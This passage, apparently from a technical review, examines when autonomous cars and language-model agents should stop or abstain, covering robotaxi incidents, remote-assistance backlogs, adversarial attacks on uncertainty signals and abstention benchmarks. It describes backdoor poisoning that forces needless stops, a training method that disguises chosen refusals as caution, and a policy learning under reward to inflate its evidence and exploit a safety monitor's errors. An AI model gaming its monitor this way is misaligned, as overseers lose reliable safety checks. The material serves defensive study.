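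The car was already in a safer state than the one it was trying to reach. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design that moved off at once. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, so the failure was doing it without first locating the pedestrian.

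The European Commission's rules, which did not apply in California, might not have prevented this. They require a car that has crashed to aim to stop and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. They also require a safety check before the car resumes normal operation, but that check could come after a pull-over like this one.

### One cause, many stopped cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

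Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some added to the congestion while they waited for replies. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, and it doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

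On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters reported that police blamed a "system failure", that nobody was injured and that passengers could get out. However, being able to get out is little help next to moving traffic, and Gioino (2026) describes passengers as trapped for up to two hours in cars that had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos showing that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped taxis.

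The trigger in Wuhan is less clear than in San Francisco. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suggested that a communication or software fault had activated a "safe stop" in every affected car, but the investigation was still under way. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles.

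Tests of single cars can miss the danger of many cars stopping at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops needlessly once in 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour. If they all have the same cause, the whole fleet stops at once every 1,000 hours. Each car's average rate is the same, but a city can cope far more easily with one stopped car than with 1,000. Cars that share one evidential network and one vacuity threshold could all stop together if snow or a power cut made the same scene unfamiliar to every car.

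Stopped cars can also delay emergency services. The US road safety regulator found a "pattern" of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas will require emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). In California, companies face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The penalties give companies a reason to make stopped cars easier to move, but the Cruise case is a warning against making them move too readily.

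### When too many cars ask for help

Suppose ten remote helpers can each answer one request a minute, and a fleet of cars normally sends five requests a minute. A power cut raises this to 30 a minute for 20 minutes. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 400, so the last car in the queue waits 40 minutes. After requests return to normal, the helpers need 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

Kröger and Brettin expect remote operators to make more errors when they have had little to do and suddenly face several difficult cases, perhaps with incomplete data. They also list a lost radio connection among the reasons a car might stop, and in that case the remote operator may not be able to reach it.

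During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks.

The order in which helpers release the cars can also matter, as it did in San Francisco, where Stanford CIS noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. A system that treats each request separately might tell a car to move when another stopped taxi is in its way.

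Engineers can simulate a citywide failure to find out how many cars would send help requests at once. They also need to decide what a car should do if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds. Stopping at a clear kerb may be safe on a quiet street, but on an elevated road with no shoulder the car may have no safe place to wait.

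## Can an attacker, or training itself, corrupt the signal?

An attacker can corrupt the signal, and training probably can too. In tests on four kinds of Dirichlet network, tiny changes made unfamiliar images look well supported and familiar ones look unsupported. Newer defences reduce the damage but don't prevent it. Training could have a similar effect without an attacker, because a policy that earns reward for finishing tasks loses reward when it stops. This claim about training is based on reasoning about how training works, not on an experiment.

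### What an attacker could gain

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues describe two goals an attacker might have in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. The first is to lower the reported uncertainty, which can make a system accept an input that a person should have checked, and the car would drive into the flooded underpass. An attacker can also raise the uncertainty to make a system refuse inputs it could have handled. Their example is a hospital that becomes overloaded because its software asks for more analysis of patients who don't need it.

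In the second case, the attacker only has to make the policy stop needlessly. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that act only if a separate check proves that small changes to the input would not change the answer. By tampering with 1 per cent of the training data, they cut the share of predictions that passed this check by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences, adapted to this attack, had little or no effect.

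Lorenz and colleagues' point about fallbacks applies to any stop rule, although they did not test evidential networks. If a system normally refers one case in 50 to a person and an attacker makes it refer every case, the fallback needs 50 times its usual capacity. Without that capacity, the system must leave cases waiting or handle them less carefully.

The attacker could also be the system's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes Mirage, a training method that raises uncertainty for chosen kinds of input while keeping the predicted labels correct. An owner could use it to turn away certain customers and present the refusals as caution.

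### Attacks on the label

Sensoy and colleagues altered test images with a one-step method that uses a network's own gradients to push it towards a wrong answer. On handwritten digits, dropout sampling kept the highest accuracy but was confident in its mistakes. The evidential network was highly uncertain when it was wrong, on both digits and photographs, which Sensoy and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. *AEGIS* (2026) similarly reports that an evidential network had higher entropy on several kinds of altered image than on clean ones.

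But the alterations in the 2018 test were designed to change the label, not to lower the uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean probabilities, so the test provides little evidence about vacuity.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) ran a harder test on four Dirichlet models: the 2018 evidential network, a Posterior Network, a later version of the Prior Network, and a network that imitates an ensemble. The test used two datasets of images and two of numerical measurements. The stronger attack adjusted each input repeatedly while keeping it within a set radius of the original. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph change by about 0.01.

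They first altered photographs to change the predicted label, then checked whether differential entropy, which measures how flat the Dirichlet is, could separate the altered photographs from the originals. The table gives the AUPR in per cent.

| Model | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential network | 48 | 46 | 43 |
| Posterior Network | 63 | 42 | 31 |
| Prior Network | 53 | 56 | 35 |
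| Imitated ensemble | 56 | 57 | 31 |

With one altered image for each original, guessing scores 50 and a completely reversed ranking scores 31. At the largest radius, two of the models therefore assigned higher certainty to nearly all the altered images than to the originals. The Posterior Network and the imitated ensemble did better against a one-step attack, so the encouraging result from 2018 may be partly due to a weak attack.

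An attacker can corrupt softmax confidence too. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested how well the top softmax probability of 14 networks detects altered images. The AUROC was 37 per cent for the smallest alterations and 2 per cent for the largest, because the attack made the networks very confident in the wrong class.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

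Kopetzki and colleagues then aimed the attack at differential entropy. They altered either familiar photographs to look unfamiliar or unfamiliar images to look familiar, and left the other group unchanged. The table gives the AUPR for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

| Model | No attack | Familiar images altered, radius 0.1 | Familiar images altered, radius 0.5 | Unfamiliar images altered, radius 0.1 | Unfamiliar images altered, radius 0.5 |
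|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential network | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Imitated ensemble | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |

On the full standard test sets, guessing would score about 28 and a completely reversed ranking about 15. Six of the eight scores at radius 0.5 are worse than guessing. A stop rule based on this signal would tend to stop for familiar images and act on unfamiliar ones.

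On one set of numerical measurements, the Posterior Network scored 32.1 when the attack altered unfamiliar inputs at radius 0.5, but 99.4 at radius 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density model may explain this apparent recovery. However, an attacker allowed a large change can also make a small one, so a larger radius can't make a network safer. The higher score must mean that the attack's search failed, and a better search might succeed.

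### Feature collapse

Density-based evidence can be as high for an altered image as for a training image, because the density model receives only the image's features. Two inputs with the same features get the same evidence. Researchers use the term feature collapse when different inputs have the same features. Ordinary training encourages this, because keeping information that doesn't help separate the training classes doesn't lower the training loss. An attacker can also search for pairs of inputs with nearly the same features.

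Many pairs of different images can have identical features. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If a network reduced them to 64 features using only weighted sums, at least 3,008 independent directions of change would leave every feature the same. Real networks are more complicated, but any continuous function that reduces 3,072 numbers to 64 must give some different inputs identical features.

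One response is to train the network to roughly preserve distances:

a × distance between inputs ≤ distance between features ≤ b × distance between inputs

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit restricts how far a small change to the input can move the features. The lower limit can't hold everywhere if there are fewer features than input values. The pixel distance between two images is also a poor guide to danger. A shadow across the road changes many pixels and a child's ball changes few, so a network that preserved these distances might stop for the shadow but not for the ball.

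Features can still help detect attacks. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, a score based on how far the features moved under small test changes detected altered images with an AUROC of 89 to 94 per cent. But the attacks were not designed to defeat that score, and the paper does not claim robustness against attacks that are.

### Adversarial training

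The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. Malinin and Gales used it in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) to train Prior Networks to give altered inputs high uncertainty. When Kopetzki and colleagues tried standard adversarial training on their four models, it made the labels harder to change but did not make altered images easier to detect. Pandey and colleagues found that adversarial training of evidential networks is also sensitive to the weight of the evidence penalty and can become ineffective.

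In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) show that earlier adversarial training methods with higher accuracy under attack were often worse at distinguishing their errors from correct predictions. With errors limited to 5 per cent, three leading methods could accept only 18 to 26 per cent of attacked images.

Their own method trains an evidential network to keep the logarithm of each concentration parameter stable when an image is altered. If each logarithm changes by at most ρ, the Dirichlet strength S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ. With ρ = 0.1, vacuity could rise or fall by at most about 10 per cent. Training encourages a small ρ but does not guarantee one.

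The method averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across ordinary and attacked photographs, compared with 70.3 for the earlier method with the best trade-off. It also ranked errors better, but still misclassified about 44 per cent of attacked images. Sournac and colleagues used entropy to decide which predictions to reject, and their main tests attacked the label, so they did not establish how well vacuity would survive a direct attack.

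They also removed the stability term, and average accuracy fell to 20 per cent. They conclude that the evidential loss alone is not robust. However, an average of 20 per cent means that accuracy on ordinary images was at most 40 per cent, so this version had barely learned the task. Its low accuracy is weak evidence about the robustness of a well-trained evidential network.

Ledda and colleagues tested direct attacks on the entropy of 23 adversarially trained softmax networks. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce. On CIFAR-10, where the largest possible gap is 2.30 nats, the networks' average gaps ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, excluding one network whose result they consider unreliable. In a separate test on labelling every pixel of an image, the average gap was 2.64 nats for an undefended network and 0.25 nats for a defended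 one.

The protection was uneven. Six of the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on images from new classes similar to the training classes, altered to look familiar. The alterations lowered AUROC from 82–84 per cent to 64–68 per cent for five networks, and from 84 to 35 per cent for the sixth.

Adversarial training can also cause needless stops. Ledda and colleagues show that, for two options, it shifts a true probability z to

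z − β(2z − 1)

where β is how far an attacker can move the network's probability. With β = 0.1, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.82. A car that acts only above 0.85 would then stop for no good reason, unless engineers refitted the threshold.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that small alterations to an input don't change a decision. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy as familiar or unfamiliar, and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees that the decision will withstand larger alterations. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the system tests a limited number of copies.

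A stable vote can still be wrong. For example, a detector that labels every image familiar is perfectly stable but cannot pick out the unfamiliar ones. At the lowest noise level that Kopetzki and colleagues used, one adversarially trained Prior Network got a guaranteed correct answer for 99.8 per cent of familiar images and for none of the unfamiliar ones. At the next noise level, it got a guaranteed correct answer for none of the familiar images and all of the unfamiliar ones.

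In the published version of their study, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while median smoothing, which takes the median uncertainty over noisy copies of the input, made the models significantly more robust. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker can move the input by at most σ/2, the median for the original input must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the scores for the altered one. If that whole range is below the vacuity threshold, the policy would have acted on the original input too.

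Randomized smoothing takes many forward passes, so an evidential network loses its main advantage over an ensemble. The guarantee also covers only small alterations to the input, so it can't ensure high vacuity in a flooded underpass, which differs too much from a dry one. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing guarantees with rules that reject uncertain predictions, which is closer to what a stop rule needs.

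### When stopping costs reward

Suppose engineers continue to train the driving policy by trial and error, with a reward for each completed journey. The same network outputs the actions and the evidence, and the car stops when vacuity exceeds 0.5. For a given kind of scene, the expected reward is

P(act) × value of acting + P(stop) × value of stopping

If acting earns more reward on average, training can make the car act more often. It can do this by raising the evidence until vacuity falls below 0.5, even if the network has learned nothing new about the scene.

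Whether training pushes the policy's evidence outputs up or down depends on how heavily the reward penalises accidents. Suppose completing a journey gives a reward of 1, stopping gives 0, and acting in unfamiliar scenes causes an accident 5 per cent of the time. With an accident penalty of 10, the average reward for acting is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so training favours higher evidence outputs. With a penalty of 100, the average is −4.05, so training favours lower ones. However large the penalty, it has no effect if the simulator never includes the kind of scene that causes accidents.

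Even with the right penalties, the evidence output would become a learned choice about when to stop and would no longer measure how much support the network has. Like an added "stop" option, it would be reliable only in scenes similar to those used to train it.

Training for reward can change the evidence output through features it shares with the policy, even when the stopping rule is a fixed threshold. The threshold does weaken the direct pressure on the evidence, because a small change in vacuity usually doesn't change the decision and so no gradient passes back. Engineers can also add pressure if they train several versions and keep the one that completes the most journeys, since they will tend to choose one that outputs high evidence.

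This is still only an argument, though two earlier results bear on it. Sensoy and colleagues note that when a misleading pattern has few counter-examples, reducing the evidence for it can raise the total loss, so the network may keep producing that evidence. Their point concerns training on labels rather than reward, but it shows that a network can produce unjustified evidence because doing so lowers its loss. The accumulator policy of Agarwal and colleagues learned from reward, with a penalty for waiting. It scored worse at every noise level when it learned both its evidence and its threshold than when it learned the threshold alone, but we can't tell from the scores whether excessive evidence was the cause.

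### Keeping the evidence away from the reward

The simplest remedy is to prevent training on the reward from changing the evidence output or any features it uses. The policy then has to use fixed features or learn its own, which reduces performance somewhat or adds computing time.

A further step is to add a separate monitor. Gao and colleagues describe methods that train a second network to estimate the uncertainty of the first network's predictions. SEVI's safety critic is similar, because it learns from safety violations instead of task rewards. A monitor needs its own training data and adds to the running time. It also needs updating as the policy changes, because the policy may start to propose actions unlike any the monitor has trained on. If both networks learn from the same recordings, they may fail in the same scenes.

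During training, the policy can also learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes, much as an attacker would. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 1 per cent of dangerous shortcuts and the policy tries 200 different ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 per cent. If that shortcut earns more reward, the policy will learn to repeat it.

Engineers can look for this by keeping a set of staged unfamiliar scenes out of training and measuring vacuity on them before and after the policy learns from reward. If vacuity falls although the policy has seen nothing relevant, the evidence has become inflated. The scenes are expensive to stage, and engineers can't also use them to choose between versions of the policy, because that would bring back the pressure to inflate evidence.

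## Do evidence signals work for language-model agents?

Evidence signals work only partly for language-model agents. Scores computed from a model's logits or internal activity can help identify its wrong answers. But in a direct test on a small model, standard evidential training did not make the reported evidence track the amount of relevant training text. Agents also often continue after recognising that their information is useless or missing. Explicit instructions change this in some tests, but in others it takes software that enforces a stop.

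### One token and a whole answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a search engine or a robot arm.

Some critics conclude that a language model cannot signal missing knowledge, because softmax can give the same probabilities when the model lacks knowledge as when many continuations are equally good. On this view, training the model to write "I don't know" only makes that sentence more likely.

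The argument holds for a single token. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's open model LLaMA-2 to name an American president. The most probable first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names are correct. The top probability was very high for a question about the future of the universe, for which the model had only one hypothesis. An agent that stopped when the top probability was low would stop on the easy question and answer the unsolved one.

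But an agent's output is longer than one token, so a model can give the whole sentence "I don't know" a high probability, much as a driving policy can have a fifth action for stopping. The model still has to learn when to write that sentence, so tests must check whether it writes it at the right times.

Models can also write down a confidence level. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error of these levels for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was 0.01 on school mathematics but 0.38 on short factual questions. Isotonic regression, which rescales the levels without reversing their order, cut the error on factual questions to 0.01. A probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes its logits), did equally well. As with image classifiers, though, a low calibration error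 doesn't show that either method separates known facts from unknown ones.

### The largest logits as evidence

Ma and colleagues' method, LogTokU, needs no retraining:

1. Take the K largest logits at each step and use them as the concentration parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Compute aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of that Dirichlet.
3. Compute epistemic uncertainty as K / Σ(α_k + 1), which is vacuity with the logits as evidence.
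4. Score each token's reliability as 1 / (aleatoric × epistemic), and average the scores of the least reliable tokens in the answer.

With K = 2, logits of (20, 18) and (30, 28) both give softmax probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second.

One objection is that the training loss is also the same for both pairs. Ma and colleagues reply that cross-entropy can be rewritten as an evidential loss plus terms that restrain the logits, so the logits' scale affects training. Rewriting the loss doesn't show this, because the total still doesn't depend on the logits' common level. As with the energy score, the largest logits may still rise as a by-product of training, which could be why the method works.

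Ma and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating correct from incorrect answers. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 64.3 | 49.2 | 71.8 |
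| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 72.5 | 53.7 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 69.1 | 49.5 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA-3, 3 billion | 68.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 66.5 | 54.0 | 73.6 |
| LLaMA-3, 70 billion | 64.0 | 62.9 | 69.7 |

The reliability score combines both kinds of uncertainty, so the table doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. A second experiment used epistemic uncertainty alone. The models labelled the emotion in tweets and added a second label only when epistemic uncertainty was low. This rule scored 1.6 to 11.4 points higher than the best alternative.

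The reliability score has a serious flaw as a stop signal. If one token dominates, aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero and reliability is high, however little evidence there is. A confident answer on an unfamiliar subject would therefore not trigger a stop.

Other researchers have built on the method. *INSIGHT* (2025) adapts its measures to vision-language-action models, so that a robot can ask for help. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to closed models by passing their answers through an open proxy model and using the proxy's logits. The evidence then comes from the proxy, and either model may lack knowledge that the other has.

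### Evidential fine-tuning

In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), Li, Rügamer and colleagues instead retrain the model on multiple-choice questions, so the options are the letters A to D rather than the whole vocabulary. Ordinary evidential training can make a model overconfident, especially with little training data. Their method, IB-EDL, adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the model's internal representation keeps. This is meant to keep only the evidence needed for a correct prediction.

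On Llama3-8B, IB-EDL generally kept or improved accuracy and lowered calibration error. Its reported AUROC for detecting unfamiliar questions from vacuity was 85 to 95 per cent, but McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, traced most of this result to a mistake in the evaluation. The released code used four options for the familiar questions and five for the unfamiliar ones, although 99.5 per cent of the questions in two of the three unfamiliar sets have four. Vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of options, so raising K from 4 to 5 increases vacuity by 25 per cent if S stays the same.

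McNamara re-ran the released code with equal numbers of options. The familiar questions covered elementary science. The table gives the AUROC for vacuity as a percentage.

| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, five options against four | IB-EDL, four against four | Ordinary evidential training, four against four |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | 96.1 | 59.6 | 54.6 |
| School science, hard | 96.7 | 67.0 | 60.1 |
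| Common sense | 94.1 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics | 97.9 | 86.5 | 91.8 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so McNamara had to drop those whose answer was E, which changed the test set. The released code for mathematics was correct, and McNamara introduced the mismatch deliberately.

The low scores for school science may partly reflect how similar those questions are to the training questions. Vacuity worked much better for mathematics, which differs more from the training questions. But ordinary evidential training beat the bottleneck there, and the gap was wider in McNamara's own reimplementation (89.8 compared with 72.3).

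The strength of the bottleneck also needs tuning for each case. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) found that the best setting did not carry over between models or datasets. On the hard science questions, making the penalty 11 times stronger raised one model's calibration error from 0.04 to 0.16.

### Evidence as a count of training text

Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether a language model's S can represent how much relevant text the model trained on. The tiny model predicted the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight, so Wang could count exactly how often each eight-character string occurred in the training chapters.

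Wang's network outputs the mean probabilities and S separately, because the standard evidential form ties them together. If every concentration parameter is at least one, a top probability of 0.9 requires

S ≥ (K − 1) / 0.1

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can give one token a probability of 90 per cent only if S is at least about 500,000. Vacuity is then at most about 0.1, so the model cannot give a token that probability and also indicate that it has little evidence.

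Separating the outputs removes this restriction but does not give S a meaning. Wang therefore trained one version with a standard evidential loss and another with cross-entropy plus a term that pushes S towards the true count. The second version received the counts for only 80 per cent of the strings, and the first two rows below cover the other 20 per cent.

| | Standard evidential loss | Trained on counts |
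|---|---|---|
| Correlation of S with the count, allowing for confidence | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in which the more frequent string has the higher S | 53% | 82% |
| AUROC for detecting strings absent from the training text | 51% | 77% |

A version with cross-entropy and no counts did no better than the evidential one, so the improvement came from the counts. Even then, S was a poor estimate of the count. Always guessing one typical count was more accurate on average, because most strings are rare.

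The better evidence also failed as a stop signal. The model got about 52 per cent of characters wrong. When Wang ranked predictions by vacuity and averaged the error rate over all levels of coverage, the result was also about 52 per cent, no better than random ordering. Ranking by ordinary entropy lowered this to 28 per cent. More than half of the errors were on strings the model had trained on, often because several next characters were plausible.

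Exact strings are a narrow measure of support because a large model can answer a question that never appeared in those words. Wang suggests choosing a target that suits the decision, such as whether a retrieved document supports the answer.

### A stop token with its own reward

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave out the amount of evidence and add a stop token to the vocabulary. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the stop token ends the answer and earns a fixed reward r. The reward represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person. If the model stops at some step with probability p, its expected reward is

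p × r + (1 − p) × value of continuing

This is linear in p, so the best p is either 0 or 1. Under Chow's rule, applied at every token, the model should stop when the value of continuing is below r and otherwise write the next token.

The exact stopping rule is circular because the value of continuing depends on when the model would stop later. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by using the probability that the original model, which never stops early, would answer correctly. They prove that, if this probability is known exactly, the resulting rule does at least as well as both never stopping early and deciding from the question alone.

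The rule can still stop too early. Suppose r is 0.3 and the chance of success is 0.28, so the rule stops and earns 0.3. Suppose also that the next few lines would reveal whether the approach works, raising the chance to 0.9 in one case out of five and lowering it to 0.125 in the others. Waiting for those lines before deciding would earn 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 on average. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting. As with the untested coin, it is a reason to measure more than the mean.

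In practice, a probe estimates the chance of success from the language model's hidden states at every token, and software ends the answer when the estimate falls below a threshold. The model doesn't choose the stop token itself. Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on finished answers that they had marked right or wrong.

On competition mathematics, Phi-3-mini answered 16 per cent of problems correctly when it never stopped early. When the rule let it finish only the most promising tenth of its answers, 64 per cent of those were correct, compared with 34 per cent for the best method that decided whether to stop at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43 to 91 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the best fixed-point method. A probe trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on competition problems, but the experiment doesn't show how it would perform outside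 mathematics.

### Abstaining when information is missing

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain without a probe. The researchers asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and judged that 32 per cent of the 500 questions lacked necessary information. They then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, from 1,636 unanswerable and 1,636 answerable questions about videos of indoor scenes. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each respondent abstained.

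| | Unclear which object | Information not in the video | False assumption | All five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 52 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 86 | 40 | 43 |
| People | 89 | 99 | 94 | 91 |

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, each paired with a photograph. Examples include a request for a rubber duck when there is none and a request to pick up a block without touching it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39 per cent of the instructions, and a model designed for robot planning abstained on 16.5 per cent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference to abstention, and more reasoning reduced it.

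Adding examples and an instruction to abstain when appropriate raised the robot-planning model's score from 18 to 94 per cent on a sample of 1,000 tasks. This suggests that much of the failure came from how the model interpreted its task. But every task in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show whether the robot would still carry out sensible instructions.

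Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, avoid this problem with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in a pair shows the outcome. In the other, a wall may hide the outcome or the video may end before tumbling dice settle. In some pairs the video stays the same and the question has no answer. The score is

accuracy when answerable × (abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

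with negative differences counted as zero, so always abstaining and never abstaining both score 0. The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.29. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.57. That model, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then abstained on 86 per cent of unanswerable cases, up from 30, and on only 5 per cent of answerable ones. The same prompt made a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, abstain on 26 per cent of answerable cases.

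Pramono and colleagues argue that the models encode that information is missing but fail to express this. They trained probes on the hidden states of three open models to tell answerable cases from unanswerable ones, then tested the probes on a different kind of missing information. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 57 to 91 per cent, and it was similar when they included only cases where the model had confidently made up an answer. They chose the best layer using the test data, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

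The researchers also changed the hidden states directly, by adding the average difference between the states for unanswerable and answerable cases. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable videos from 11 to 54 per cent under the prompt that invited abstention, but only from 0 to 1 per cent under the ordinary prompt. The signal can therefore affect abstention in this model, but the prompt largely determines whether it does. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the change increased abstention under both prompts. Because the intervention made the models refuse questions they could have answered, it is evidence about how abstention works rather than a way to improve it.

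These three benchmarks mostly test whether the scene or the instruction contains enough information. A model could have trained on millions of similar kitchens and still not know which pillow a person means. Vacuity could be low then, so these results provide little evidence about whether vacuity would detect an unfamiliar kitchen. Newer models may score higher than those tested.

### Searching on after useless results

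Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured agents' judgments of their evidence separately from their next actions. Seven agents answered questions that each required facts from two paragraphs, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs, the tool failed and returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. At each step, the researchers asked the agent whether the latest result was useful or useless. They asked this in a copy of the conversation so that the question did not affect the run.

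The agents whose answers the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered in at most 7 per cent of cases and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the software made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

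An agent might stop late in a run because time is running out. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step. For all four open models, agents that had received only useless results answered less often than agents that had received a useful one earlier, by 2 to 11 percentage points. If useless results led agents to stop and answer, the first group should have answered more often.

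They then tried several remedies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over runs with a working tool, a failing tool and a tool that failed part of the time.

| Agent | No help | Rule stated in the prompt | Action limit stated | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 21 | 33 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 44 | 46 | 47 |
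| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 53 | 58 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | – | – | 60 |

The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Stating this rule in the prompt helped little, and a running count of useless results did little for most of the smaller models. Stating the action limit worked about as well as enforcement, but the three smaller models mostly waited for their last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth action, made about twice as many searches with a failing tool and gained nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help.

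The enforced rule doesn't depend much on the agent's own judgement, because a simple check for words shared between the question and the search result worked about as well. A random signal that returned "useless" equally often was 1 to 3 percentage points worse, so part of the gain came from making agents finish.

In this experiment, an agent that stopped searching had to answer from memory, which can itself do harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 170 of its 284 forced answers. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the software should make the agent report that its search has failed.
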